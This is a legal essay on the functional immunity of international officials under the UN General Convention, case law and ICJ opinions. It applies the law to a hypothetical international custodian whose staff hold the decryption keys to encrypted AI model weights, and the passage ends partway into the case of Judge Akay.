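# Functional immunity of international officials and the protection of staff who hold decryption keys

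## International custodians, encrypted AI weights and the people who hold the keys

Functional immunity under international law stops courts and authorities from using legal process (a suit, a charge, a summons, a disclosure order) against the staff of international organizations over what they say and do in their official capacity. It continues after they leave the job. States accept this limit on their courts because an organization whose members disagree cannot work if any one member can pressure the staff. The United Nations relies on it, and so do the nuclear inspectors in Vienna and the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague. In the last few years, writers on AI governance have proposed international bodies that would control access to the most capable AI models, and some of their employees might hold cryptographic keys.

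Suppose an international body acts as a custodian, storing encrypted AI models and releasing them only on conditions that states have agreed. Its offices and servers are in country A. One of its employees, a national of country B, controls the key to a model that the conditions do not yet allow anyone to use. Two police officers from country A come to her office with a court order for the key. She commits an offence under A's law if she refuses, but if she complies, she breaks the custodian's rules and A's government can read the model.

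This case is hypothetical. No international custodian of encrypted AI weights is known to exist, so any claim about its staff's legal position is inferred from the law on other organizations.

### The key and the cipher

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, hundreds of billions of them or more in the largest models, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, the weights are a single computer file, and obtaining it is equivalent to having trained the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) more cautiously says that a thief can use the full model cheaply only in some cases. The thief still needs chips and engineers to run the model, which a government can usually find more easily than a criminal gang can.

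Encryption scrambles the file with a mathematical procedure, the cipher, which only the right key can reverse. Under AES-256, a widely used standard, the key is a string of 256 binary digits, so there are about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need some 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one. The key takes up only 32 bytes and would fit on a sticky note, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills about two terabytes.

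A careful custodian would keep the key inside a tamper-resistant device rather than writing it down, and would give the employee a card and passcode to operate it. The employee is a key-holder under either arrangement, and so is a colleague who controls only one of several shares that must be combined to form a key. The device changes little for the police, since they need the employee's cooperation either way.

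Other parts of AI governance also depend on a small secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips that would report their location to inspectors. They see the chip's private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts it can fake the location. Attacks get easier when a person holds the secret. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists coercion, bribery and disgruntled employees among the attack routes that cybersecurity research usually underexplores. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading AI developers concede they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service.

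Those warnings mostly concern covert pressure, but the police in country A can act openly, and they can put pressure on the person who holds the key instead of trying to break the encryption. In Britain, for example, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities order a person to disclose a key, and anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in a national security case.

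A capable state might bypass the employee and steal the weights from a working data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, although it also notes that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. A data centre that runs a model has to decrypt the weights to use them, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies that moment as the window of vulnerability. A custodian that only stores weights, however, does not decrypt them until a release. Its key-holders are therefore probably the easiest target, so long as it has the only copy or all other copies are at least as well guarded.

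### Published designs

States have a practical reason to want an arrangement of this kind. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave several European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and on 1 July it lifted the order. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) uses the episode to argue that mid-sized countries should build models together, but it also supports the case for a custodian. European users might have kept access during those weeks if a copy had been held abroad and no single government could block its release, though Washington would first have had to allow the deposit.

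*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), contains the proposal closest to the invented case, called model locking. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, so that the developer could train and test a model on approved chips but could not deploy it or move it elsewhere without a decryption key. A separate body, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organization or a consortium of safety evaluators, would assess the model's risks and decide whether to issue the key. In a more advanced version, several parties would have to authorize a release jointly. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could still misuse the model in-house. The scheme also needs new chips, which they estimate would take one to five years of research.

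Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss custody as a way to make promises credible. In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets for two or more contracting parties. In their version, the United States would place money or computing chips in escrow and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see three difficulties: when to return the assets, how large the deposit must be, and what happens if a state with powerful AI seizes the deposit. Their partial answer to seizure is that the escrow holder could destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack.

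Whoever gets the key to encrypted weights can copy them and leave the deposit looking untouched, whereas seizing money from escrow visibly deprives the other side of it. Encrypted weights are also easier to destroy than a warehouse of chips. If the custodian erases every copy of the key and no readable copy of the weights exists elsewhere, they are lost for good. More therefore depends on the few people who control the key.

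*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips in tamper-proof enclosures that would encrypt weights before they leave the device, possibly so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. Gekker and colleagues call for a "secure weight module", a sealed device that holds the weights and runs the model internally, and they suggest that this kind of hardware custody could support international verification. They expect the full module to be several years away. Under such designs, no employee could type in a key and hand over a readable file, but people would still decide which devices count as approved and sign the updates. Gekker and colleagues write that the question of who generates, holds and rotates the keys has "significant policy implications" and "must be addressed early".

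The most specific institutional plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes a joint project of nine founding states led by the United States. The project would encrypt its model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, and decryption would require two-thirds of them, or six. This is meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has built something powerful. The people holding the parts might well be government employees rather than international staff. An order from their government to hand over or withhold a part would then be an ordinary instruction from their employer, and functional immunity as international officials would not apply.

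These proposals contain very little on the legal protection of staff. Forethought's plain-English draft treaty covers voting shares, profits and the location of data centres, but has no clause on staff immunities. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips, mandates and audits in their account of model locking, but do not say what happens to an official who refuses to issue a key. Patell and Guest worry about a state raiding the escrow, but not about it arresting the escrow agent. Gekker and colleagues do address coercion of employees, and propose repeated vetting, including checks on finances and foreign contacts. Vetting may identify an employee whom a foreign service could bribe, but it does not protect an honest employee who receives a court order.

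### Forcing a release and blocking one

The police in the hypothetical case want the weights released, but a government might also want to block a release. Suppose the agreed conditions have been met and a group of states is entitled to a model for cyber defence, but country A does not want them to have it. Blocking a release is much easier than forcing one. An employee under pressure to release the weights may refuse, or may control only part of what is needed, whereas A can block a release just by keeping her from doing her job for long enough. It could arrest her on an unrelated charge or cancel her residence permit, without ever mentioning a key.

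A forced release is also close to irreversible. Once A's agencies have copied the file, a court ruling a year later that the order was unlawful will not retrieve it. A custodian can often resolve a blocked release by appointing someone else, provided that it planned for a replacement and the delay has not already done the harm. Protection that relies on argument and litigation after the event is therefore more useful against obstruction than against extraction.

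The pressure on a key holder also depends on which state is applying it. The host state, A, has the police, the courts and the servers within reach, so it can act quickly. It has also usually made the most detailed promises to the organization. The home state, B, issues her passport, may be where her family lives, and can often apply its criminal law to what its nationals do abroad. It may also expect a loyalty from her that no other government does. If she is a local hire, A and B are the same country, and she has no foreign government to take up her case. A third state, C, may never have promised the custodian anything, but it has to wait for her to travel or act from a distance by refusing a visa, freezing her bank account or asking A to extradite her.

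(Criminals can threaten a key-holder too. Immunity is no use there, because it restrains authorities, and she needs the ordinary protection of the police.)

### Where immunities come from

The employee needs a rule that binds country A. For a United Nations official, the starting point would be Article 105 of the UN Charter. It requires every member state to give UN officials the privileges and immunities "necessary for the independent exercise of their functions", and leaves the details to later conventions. The wording is broad but covers only the UN.

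The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, usually called the General Convention, sets out the details. The General Assembly adopted it in February 1946. Article V covers officials, meaning staff members in specified categories, and Article VI covers experts on mission, who carry out a task for the UN without being on its staff. By 2016, 162 of the UN's 193 members had joined. Those that have not are still bound by Article 105 of the UN Charter, but it is much less detailed. A 1947 convention provides similar protections for the specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. About 130 states have joined it, but the United States has not.

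A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organization and the state where it has its seat. The UN made one with the United States in 1947. These agreements cover practical matters such as when police may enter the building and which staff may enter and stay in the country. If country A hosted a custodian, its foreign ministry would consult this agreement first, but the agreement would not bind B or C.

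Police officers and judges mostly apply national law. British courts do not apply a treaty directly unless Parliament has given it effect, which for international organizations is usually done by an order under the International Organisations Act 1968. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the President designate an organization by executive order. Its staff then have immunity for official acts under American law, even where no treaty requires it. The President can also withdraw the designation under the Act, so a custodian that relied only on such an order would depend on the continued goodwill of a government that might later want the key.

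How much of this would apply to a new custodian depends on its legal form. If the General Assembly set it up as part of the UN, Article 105 and the General Convention would apply to its officials from the start. An independent treaty organization would start with whatever immunities its founders wrote into the treaty or granted separately. A private foundation would start with none, even if its board were international. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for example, began as a foundation under Swiss law. It obtained immunities in Switzerland through a headquarters agreement in 2004 and in the United States through an executive order in 2006. Each grant applied in only one country. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, gives an organization any immunity without such a grant, so a custodian would be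 unwise to rely on it to protect its keys.

A treaty also binds only the states that join it. If Forethought's nine founding states agreed to a generous immunity clause and no other state signed, the clause would not oblige the other 184 UN members to protect the project's staff. The treaty would give a key-holder changing planes in one of those countries no more immunity than any other foreigner.

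## What functional immunity covers and what it leaves out

Suppose that the custodian works for the UN and that country A has joined the General Convention. Her lawyer would start with Article V and could easily show that she is an official. In December 1946 the General Assembly extended Article V to all UN staff except those recruited locally and paid by the hour. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, found no sign that this practice had changed in its advisory opinion of 22 October 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

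### What Article V provides

Section 18(a) bars legal process against officials over anything they say, write or do "in their official capacity". The rest of Section 18 deals with practical matters. Officials pay no tax on their UN salaries, are exempt from national service and can bring in their furniture duty-free when they take up their posts. They and their dependants are also exempt from immigration restrictions.

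Functional immunity covers what officials do in their official capacity. If a UN economist writes a report accusing a minister of fraud, the minister cannot sue her for it and a prosecutor cannot charge her with defaming him. If she runs over a cyclist while driving on a day off, she has no more protection than any other driver. Section 22, on experts, expressly preserves the immunity after the mission ends. Section 18 has no equivalent sentence, but lawyers generally read it the same way, because a government that could charge her once she retired could use that threat against her throughout her career.

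An ambassador who runs over a cyclist has personal immunity, which covers both private and official acts while he is in office. He also has inviolability, which bars the police from arresting him or searching his papers, whether or not a court could hear the case. Both protections come from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. Family members in a diplomat's household generally get the same protection (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2025). Once the ambassador's posting ends and he has had time to leave, he keeps immunity only for official acts.

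Section 19 gives diplomatic treatment to the UN Secretary-General and assistant secretaries-general, along with their spouses and minor children. In practice, the UN also extends this to under-secretaries-general, a rank it created later. Section 22 gives experts on mission a mixture of protections.

| Status | Official acts | Private acts | Arrest | Papers and codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official (Section 18) | Immune, also after leaving | No immunity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
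| Most senior officials (Section 19) | Immune, also after leaving | Immune while in office, as a diplomat is | Barred while in office | As for a diplomat |
| Expert on mission (Section 22) | Immune, also after the mission | No express immunity from suit or charge | Barred during the mission | All papers inviolable; may use codes and sealed bags to communicate with the UN |
| Diplomat (Vienna Convention) | Immune, also after leaving | Immune while in post, with exceptions for some civil suits | Barred while in post | Papers inviolable; the embassy may use codes |

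### Arrest, papers and codes

The text of the General Convention gives a short-term expert adviser more protection than a career UN official, although other provisions narrow the gap. Section 4 makes the UN's own documents inviolable wherever they are, Section 3 protects its property from search and confiscation "by whomsoever held", and Section 10 lets it use codes. An official's work files are protected because they belong to the UN. Her private notebook is not, but an expert's probably is, because Section 22 covers "all papers and documents".

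Section 18, which covers officials, does not bar their arrest, and no other clause adds that protection. The drafters did bar arrest for experts in Section 22 and for states' representatives at UN meetings in Section 11. On a strict reading, the police may arrest an official even over an official act, and Section 18 only stops the case from going further.

The UN has long taken the opposite view, that legal process includes arrest and detention and that an arrest over official acts breaches Section 18. A 1967 UN Secretariat study of the organization's practice fits this view, since it lists cases of detained or questioned staff under the topic of immunity for official acts. The UN's reading is also more sensible, because a government that could detain an economist for a month over her report would have little need to prosecute her.

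Even on the UN's reading, Section 18 does not stop the police from arresting an official over a private matter, such as a suspected burglary. A government could therefore still block a release by arresting a key-holder on an unrelated charge if she is an ordinary official. To arrest an expert on mission for the same offence, the police would have to wait until the mission ended or the Secretary-General lifted the immunity.

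Section 22 may not fully protect experts from arrest either. *Immunity of Officers and Employees of the United Nations for Official Acts* (1947), an article in the American Journal of International Law, suggests that courts might interpret it by analogy with the US Constitution, which protects members of Congress from arrest. The US Supreme Court had limited that protection to arrests in civil cases, which had become rare, so it had almost no practical effect. The analogy seems weak because Section 22 also forbids detention, and a detained expert cannot carry out her mission, whatever the charge against her.

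Treaty drafters can avoid the argument by expressly granting immunity from arrest and detention. The 2002 Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court does this for defence counsel, in addition to giving them immunity from legal process.

### Official acts in court

The General Convention does not define an official act, so courts have had to determine case by case which acts qualify. American courts have decided several of the best-known cases because the UN has its headquarters in New York.

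William Ranollo was the chauffeur of Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General. In 1946 he was charged with speeding in New Rochelle, New York, and claimed immunity because he had been driving Lie on official business. The United States had not yet joined the General Convention, but its International Organizations Immunities Act protected official acts in similar words. In *Westchester County on Complaint of Donnelly v. Ranollo* (1946), Judge Sol Rubin refused to dismiss the charge. Even if Ranollo had been doing his job, in Rubin's view immunity was only for staff whose work the UN needed for its deliberations. A trial would have had to establish whether a chauffeur's work qualified, but none took place.

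Rubin's test has no basis in the wording of the Act or of Section 18, which both cover official acts whatever the official's rank. He was a city judge ruling on a new statute, so the decision carries little weight. The UN had not helped Ranollo's case, though. The 1947 article reports that four days before the ruling, a UN security aide told another New Rochelle magistrate that the organization would not ask for immunity for chauffeurs, and the driver in that case paid a $5 fine. Driving Lie was official work, but nobody had instructed Ranollo to speed, and Rubin did not need to decide whether the speeding was itself an official act.

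Courts have had less difficulty with espionage. Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet citizen, worked in the office planning the UN's new headquarters. The FBI arrested him in March 1949, and prosecutors charged him with spying. He claimed diplomatic immunity and refused a lawyer, so the judge, Simon Rifkind, appointed one and examined the immunity question on his own initiative. In *United States v. Coplon* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that it could try him. Rifkind reasoned that espionage was not part of Gubitchev's UN job, and that freedom from arrest for it was not necessary for the independent exercise of his functions. Because he applied the same test to arrest as to prosecution, the ruling gives some support to the UN's reading of Section 18, although he was interpreting Article 105 of the Charter and the Immunities Act.

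Gubitchev had also arrived with a Soviet diplomatic passport and the rank of third secretary in the Soviet foreign ministry. These did not give him diplomatic immunity, because the State Department had never accepted him as a diplomat and Rifkind would not review that decision. He was later convicted, and the court suspended his sentence on condition that he leave the country.

Almost thirty years later, two more Soviet employees of the UN tried a similar argument. Valdik Enger was a political affairs officer, and Rudolf Chernyayev worked in the unit for staff training and language examinations. Prosecutors accused them of obtaining documents on anti-submarine warfare from a US Navy officer. The Soviet ambassador claimed diplomatic immunity for both men. Erik Suy, the UN's chief lawyer, wrote a letter describing their jobs and stating that they were on special leave with full pay, but he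 did not claim immunity for them.

In *United States v. Enger* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey refused to dismiss the charges. By then the United States had joined the General Convention, and the State Department certified that the men had immunity under Section 18(a). Judge Frederick Lacey held that this immunity did not protect them because espionage was not a UN function. He also reasoned that the United States accepts the foreign nationals the UN hires in New York without approving each one, and in return limits their immunity to official acts. It grants full immunity to only a few people, and only after approving them. A custodian that asked its host for personal immunity for key-holders could expect the host to want to approve them too.

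The UN did not claim in either espionage case that the accused had been doing its work, so the decisions do not settle what happens when an organization says an act was official and a prosecutor calls it espionage. Lacey compared the charge with the job descriptions before any trial. That was reasonable for a man who organized language exams, but if the work itself is secret and in dispute, the same method would let the prosecutor determine whether immunity applies by choosing the charge.

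High rank does not necessarily widen the protection. Dominique Strauss-Kahn was managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when Nafissatou Diallo, a hotel housekeeper in New York, accused him of sexual assault in May 2011. He denied it. The police arrested him on 14 May, and he resigned four days later. Diallo sued him for damages in August, and prosecutors later dropped the criminal case. He conceded that the encounter had nothing to do with IMF business, so functional immunity could not help him. He argued instead that heads of specialized agencies have a diplomat's immunity under customary international law.

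In *Diallo v. Strauss-Kahn*, which the United Nations (2012) reprinted in its legal yearbook, a New York trial court rejected the argument that custom gave the head of the IMF diplomatic immunity. The 1947 convention on the specialized agencies does give their heads that immunity, but the United States never joined it, and the IMF had filed an annex preserving the narrower rule in its own charter. Judge Douglas McKeon did not believe that a rule an agency could opt out of was custom binding on everyone. Even if it were, the Immunities Act took priority in an American court, and it protects only official acts.

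Strauss-Kahn's fallback argument was that a departing diplomat keeps his immunity until he has had time to leave the country, and that his bail conditions had prevented him from leaving. McKeon replied that Strauss-Kahn had never been a member of a diplomatic mission. Once Strauss-Kahn resigned, he kept immunity only for what he had done on IMF business before 18 May.

### Waiver

An ordinary official has no immunity for private acts, so waiver matters only for acts that immunity covers. Under Section 20, officials have immunity in the interests of the UN and not for their personal benefit, so an official cannot waive her own, even if she wants to clear her name or a government has threatened her. Only the Secretary-General can waive it, or the Security Council if the case concerns the Secretary-General.

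The UN's 1946 staff regulations required officials to report any case involving their immunity to the Secretary-General immediately. An official can still undermine this rule by not reporting the case. Strauss-Kahn did not raise immunity in his criminal case, and his lawyer explained that he wanted to clear his name. Judge McKeon thought it unfair for him to then use immunity to block Diallo's civil suit, since that would deny her the chance to clear her own name.

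The Secretary-General has a duty to waive immunity as well as a right. The duty applies when, in his opinion, the immunity "would impede the course of justice" and he can lift it "without prejudice to the interests of the United Nations". If a UN driver kills a pedestrian while delivering medicine, for example, the Secretary-General should waive immunity because a court needs to hear the case and the UN loses little by allowing it. If a government wants to try a UN investigator for what she wrote in a report, immunity may impede that court too, but he can refuse to waive it because doing so would give every other investigator reason to be careful about what they write.

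The condition about the organization's interests would probably decide most cases about keys. The head of a custodian could hardly let a court compel early disclosure of a key without harming the custodian's interests. But the head would then be the obvious person to pressure. The head can grant a lawful waiver, which jailing the key-holder does not produce, and may have a budget to defend or hope for a second term.

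Under the General Convention, a waiver of the UN's own immunity must be express, and even then a court cannot seize UN property to enforce a judgment. Section 20 sets no such limits on waivers for officials, so a cautious organization would write limits into the waiver itself, for example by allowing an official to testify about one meeting and nothing else.

### Independence and impunity

The case for immunity is that international staff cannot be independent if governments can punish them for their work. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, officials may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Immunity gives that promise some legal force. Article 105, drafted at the San Francisco conference in 1945, was meant to stop any member state from hindering the UN's work or adding to its burdens. In 1949, after a UN mediator was assassinated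 in Jerusalem, the ICJ added that staff need to feel sure of the organization's protection to do their jobs properly.

The objection that people harmed by an official may have no legal remedy was popular from the start. While the Ranollo case was pending, Judge Rubin showed reporters a thick pile of letters from around the country, all of them against immunity. He also objected that the UN would be judging its own case, and did not want immunity to depend on "the whim or caprice" of whoever spoke for the UN. He preferred to grant immunity only if the US State Department certified that doing so was in the public interest. But this would let the host government decide, and staff often need protection from that government.

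Defenders usually reply that functional immunity is narrow, and note that it did not protect Gubitchev, Enger or Strauss-Kahn. They also cite Section 21, which requires the UN to cooperate with national authorities to prevent abuse, and Section 29, which requires it to provide a way of settling disputes with officials whose immunity it has not waived. Their argument that an official's home state can prosecute her is weak. According to the 1947 article, no country was likely to prosecute one of its nationals for an offence as minor as Ranollo's, and the United States had little confidence in home-state trials even in more serious cases.

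These replies work better for private crimes than for harm officials do in the course of their work. Cynthia Brzak, an American, worked for the UN refugee agency in Geneva. In New York, she and a colleague sued the UN and several senior figures, including former Secretary-General Kofi Annan, for sex discrimination. The district court dismissed the case because the UN had absolute immunity and the individuals had functional immunity. In *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that ruling and rejected her argument that it violated the US Constitution.

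UN staff can take employment complaints to the organization's internal tribunals. Outsiders generally cannot use these tribunals, though they would be the ones affected by a custodian's mistakes. A key-holder who carelessly released a dangerous model would probably have been acting in her official role, so immunity could leave the people harmed with no court to hear their claims. Founders who want strong immunity for key-holders should therefore also give outsiders an independent body that can hear claims against the custodian.

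### Armed conflict and security objections

A government that wants a powerful AI model will probably cite national security. The ICJ dealt with a similar argument in its October 2025 opinion. A year earlier, Israel's parliament had passed two laws ending cooperation with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, after Israel accused some of the agency's staff of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. UNRWA's East Jerusalem office closed and its international staff could no longer enter the occupied territory, while around 12,000 local employees kept working in Gaza. Two participants in the proceedings argued that security concerns and doubts about UNRWA's neutrality could justify limits on immunity.

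The Court rejected this. It accepted that immunity must not shield activities outside an official's functions, and that the UN has to deal with abuse. But a member state has no right to revoke immunities based on its own assessment. A state with a complaint has to use the procedures in the General Convention. It can ask the UN to investigate, or ask the Secretary-General for a waiver, and an unresolved dispute goes to the ICJ under Section 30. The UN had opened two investigations into the allegations against UNRWA staff.

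The immunities also continue to apply in wartime. The Court pointed out that the UN often works in conflict zones, where its staff particularly need protection. Israel had to respect their immunities in the occupied territory as well as in its own, because an occupying power controls what happens there. It also had to keep UN personnel safe and let local staff move freely for their work. According to UN figures that the Court cited, 366 UN personnel had been killed in Gaza between the start of the war and 20 August 2025.

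The Court explained that acts officials perform in their official capacity count as acts of the UN itself. It also held that states must give the greatest weight to the Secretary-General's view of whether an act was official, and may set that view aside only for the most compelling reasons. But it quoted a bar on arrest only when discussing experts, so it did not resolve the old disagreement about Section 18.

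Ten of the eleven judges supported the conclusion on UN immunities, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports in *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion issued on the obligations of Israel*. Israel rejected the opinion. Advisory opinions do not normally bind states. An opinion that the UN requests under Section 30 to settle a dispute is binding, but the General Assembly had not made its request on that basis.

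Kunyang Li, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026), agrees that UN immunities apply in occupied territory but finds the Court's argument fragile, since there is almost no earlier case law on the point. Li would have relied more on the practice of states and the UN. The post is mainly about UN buildings, where the Court used the same phrase about compelling reasons, and Li complains that the Court never explained what would qualify. Without that explanation, a government that wanted a key could argue that stopping a dangerous release, or getting hold of a model during a war, was a compelling reason.

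The opinion also leaves a host state one lawful option, which is to ask the organization to leave. The Court held that the UN's presence on Israel's own territory, as opposed to occupied land, depends on Israel's consent. Before asking the custodian to leave, Country A would likewise have to consult and negotiate in good faith. That would take far longer than sending two police officers to the key-holder's office, and it might give the custodian time to move its keys abroad.

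## Protection against the official's own state: the Mazilu opinion

A custodian in a dispute with its host state can move its servers and keys to another country, but its employees keep their nationality. A key-holder therefore needs to know whether she has immunity against her own government. In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges*, the International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that UN experts have this immunity, for reasons that apply equally to officials. The opinion supported the expert in that case, Dumitru Mazilu, but it did not enable him to leave Romania.

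### The missing rapporteur

In March 1984 the UN Commission on Human Rights elected Mazilu, whom Romania had nominated, to its Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities. Members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their governments. In August 1985 the Sub-Commission appointed him as a special rapporteur to study and report on human rights and young people. His report was due in 1986, but the UN postponed the Sub-Commission's session that year until August 1987.

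Neither Mazilu nor his report had arrived in Geneva when the session opened. Romania's mission told the UN that he had suffered a heart attack and was in hospital, and a telegram signed "D. Mazilu" gave the same reason. But in letters postmarked that December, Mazilu wrote that the UN's messages had not reached him and that his government would not let him travel. He later added that he had been in hospital twice, that the authorities had forced him out of his government posts, and that a commission from the foreign ministry had asked him to give up the report voluntarily. He had refused, and he complained of strong pressure on himself and his family.

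Romania said that Mazilu had asked to retire because of heart trouble and that doctors had certified him unfit for one year and then a second. It also had a substitute ready in Ion Diaconu, the new Romanian member of the Sub-Commission, who offered to write the report. The UN's Under-Secretary-General for Human Rights replied that only the Sub-Commission or a higher body could take the task away from Mazilu.

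The UN tried to get Mazilu a plane ticket through its information centre in Bucharest and offered to send someone to help him with the draft. Its telegrams about the 1988 session did not reach him, and the centre could not find him. When the UN asked to visit him, Romania's chargé d'affaires in New York answered that this was an internal matter between a citizen and his government.

The Sub-Commission voted in September 1988 to invoke the General Convention and, if Romania disputed that it applied, to seek an opinion from the ICJ. Romania did dispute this, and the request then had to pass through the Commission on Human Rights and the Economic and Social Council, which adopted it on 24 May 1989 by 24 votes to 8, with 19 abstentions. By then Mazilu had been missing from Geneva for almost two years. He still managed to send his report there in instalments, and the UN circulated it that July.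 Romania responded that since his illness he did "not possess the intellectual capacity" for such work.

### Romania's arguments and the Court's answers

Romania first denied that rapporteurs were experts on mission, because they worked for the UN only occasionally. The Court instead considered the nature of the task. It found that Mazilu was an expert on mission because the UN had asked him to do independent research and he was neither a UN official nor a state's delegate. He remained one after his seat on the Sub-Commission expired at the end of 1987. His health made no difference, because it was for the UN to decide whether to keep him. A government therefore cannot remove a UN expert by retiring him from his national job and proposing a healthier replacement.

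Romania next argued that an expert acquires immunity only when he sets off, and has it only in the country of his mission and the countries he crosses on the way. On that view, Romania could have prevented Mazilu's immunity from arising by refusing him a travel permit. The Court accepted that "mission" had once implied a journey, as "emissary" and "missionary" still suggest, but found that in both English and French the word had long since come to cover tasks in general. Section 22 applies to experts whether they travel or work at their desks, because all of them need to be independent.

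Romania also argued that an expert in his own country has immunity only for the actual activities of his mission, such as what he writes for it. That would have protected the text of Mazilu's report but left the police free to detain him over something else. The Court answered that section 15 of the General Convention expressly prevents states' representatives from invoking their main immunities against their own state, while the Convention has no such exclusion for officials or experts. This is because delegates take instructions from their governments, whereas officials and experts have to be independent of every government, including their own. The Court added that some states had filed reservations about their own nationals, which would have been unnecessary if nationals had no protection.

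The whole of Section 22, including its bar on arrest, therefore applies in an expert's home country. The Court was asked about experts, but its reasoning on independence expressly extends to officials under Article V. If the key-holder were a UN official and a citizen of country A, she could rely on that reasoning against A, although she would still have only an official's narrower protection. All fourteen judges agreed, including the one from the Soviet Union, Romania's Warsaw Pact ally.

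### Reservations and clauses on nationals

The International Court of Justice held that an expert can invoke Section 22 against her own state unless that state has made a valid reservation to it. A state joining a treaty can sometimes make a reservation to exclude or change certain terms for itself. According to the Court, Canada, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Turkey and the United States had limited Article V for their nationals or residents, and Mexico and the United States had limited Article VI.

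The reservations of six of the listed states do not remove immunity for official acts. Canada's is about income tax, those of Nepal and Thailand are about national service, and those of Laos and Turkey cover both. The United States withholds the tax and national service exemptions from its citizens and permanent residents, and reserves the right to expel foreigners who abuse their residence. Mexico's reservation would matter more to a key-holder, because it gives Mexican experts inviolability only for official papers, so a key written in a private notebook might not be protected.

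Headquarters agreements can reduce an official's protection further. They often follow Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which gives diplomats who are nationals or permanent residents of the receiving state immunity and inviolability only for official acts, unless that state grants more. Under such a clause, a custodian's head of security might have a diplomat's personal immunity if she were a foreigner, but only functional immunity if she were a citizen of the host state. An ordinary official loses much less because she never had personal immunity.

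These clauses are understandable, since states do not want some of their own citizens to be beyond the reach of their criminal law. A committee preparing for the UN's creation wrote in November 1945 that no official could be immune from criminal prosecution in his own country. Section 19, which gives the most senior UN officials a diplomat's immunities, nevertheless has no exception for nationals.

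A treaty can also let states reduce their nationals' protection while setting a minimum. Under the 2002 agreement on the immunities of the International Criminal Court, a state may declare that its nationals and permanent residents will have only a few protections, which still include immunity from arrest, immunity from legal process for official acts, and inviolability of work papers.

### An opinion without Romania's consent

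When Romania joined the General Convention in 1956, it made a reservation to Section 30, which sends disputes to the ICJ for a binding opinion. Romania would not accept the Court's jurisdiction over a dispute unless it had consented in that particular case, and it would not treat an opinion as binding. It did not consent in Mazilu's case.

The UN avoided Romania's reservation by not using Section 30. The Economic and Social Council relied only on Article 96 of the Charter, which allows authorized UN bodies to ask the Court for advice on legal questions that arise in their work. The advice is for the body that requests it and does not bind any state, so the Court did not need Romania's consent. Romania objected that the UN was separating the Convention's obligations from its rules on disputes, and so changing what Romania had agreed to. The Court replied that Romania's obligations stayed the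 same.

The Court could still have declined to answer if an opinion would in effect have settled the dispute without Romania's consent. It saw no such problem because the Council had asked only whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu. As the UN's own lawyers pointed out, the Council had not asked which immunities he had or whether Romania had violated them. The narrow question made it easier for the Court to answer, but the UN received a non-binding opinion that did not find Romania in breach.

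In *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda* (1989), Judge Shigeru Oda agreed with the result but thought the Court should have dealt explicitly with Mazilu's isolation and the travel ban, which he considered fundamental to the case. He would have declared Mazilu entitled to every facility for his mission that member states, expressly including Romania, could provide. Such a declaration would have been more useful to the UN, though it would still have been only advice.

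Mazilu's situation also shows that a government may not need legal process to obstruct an expert's work. Nobody had sued or charged him over the report. By his account, the authorities had taken away his job and refused him a travel permit, and the UN's messages were not reaching him. Section 22 helps because it entitles experts to whatever immunities their independence requires and to communicate with the UN. Section 18 contains no such general guarantee, so an ordinary official in his position would have to rely on Article 105 of the Charter.

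The Romanian revolution freed Mazilu. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's ruler, fled Bucharest on 22 December 1989, one week after the opinion, and Mazilu briefly became vice-president of the council that took power.

### Judge Akay

Aydın Sefa Akay had a stronger legal position than Mazilu. He was a former Turkish ambassador and a judge of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, which the UN Security Council created to finish the work of its tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. The Mechanism's judges work from home where possible, partly to save money. On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army attempted a coup, which the government blamed on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen. On 25 July, the Mechanism's president, Theodor Meron, assigned Akay to a panel handling a request by Augustin Ngirabatware, a convicted Rwandan, for a review of his case.

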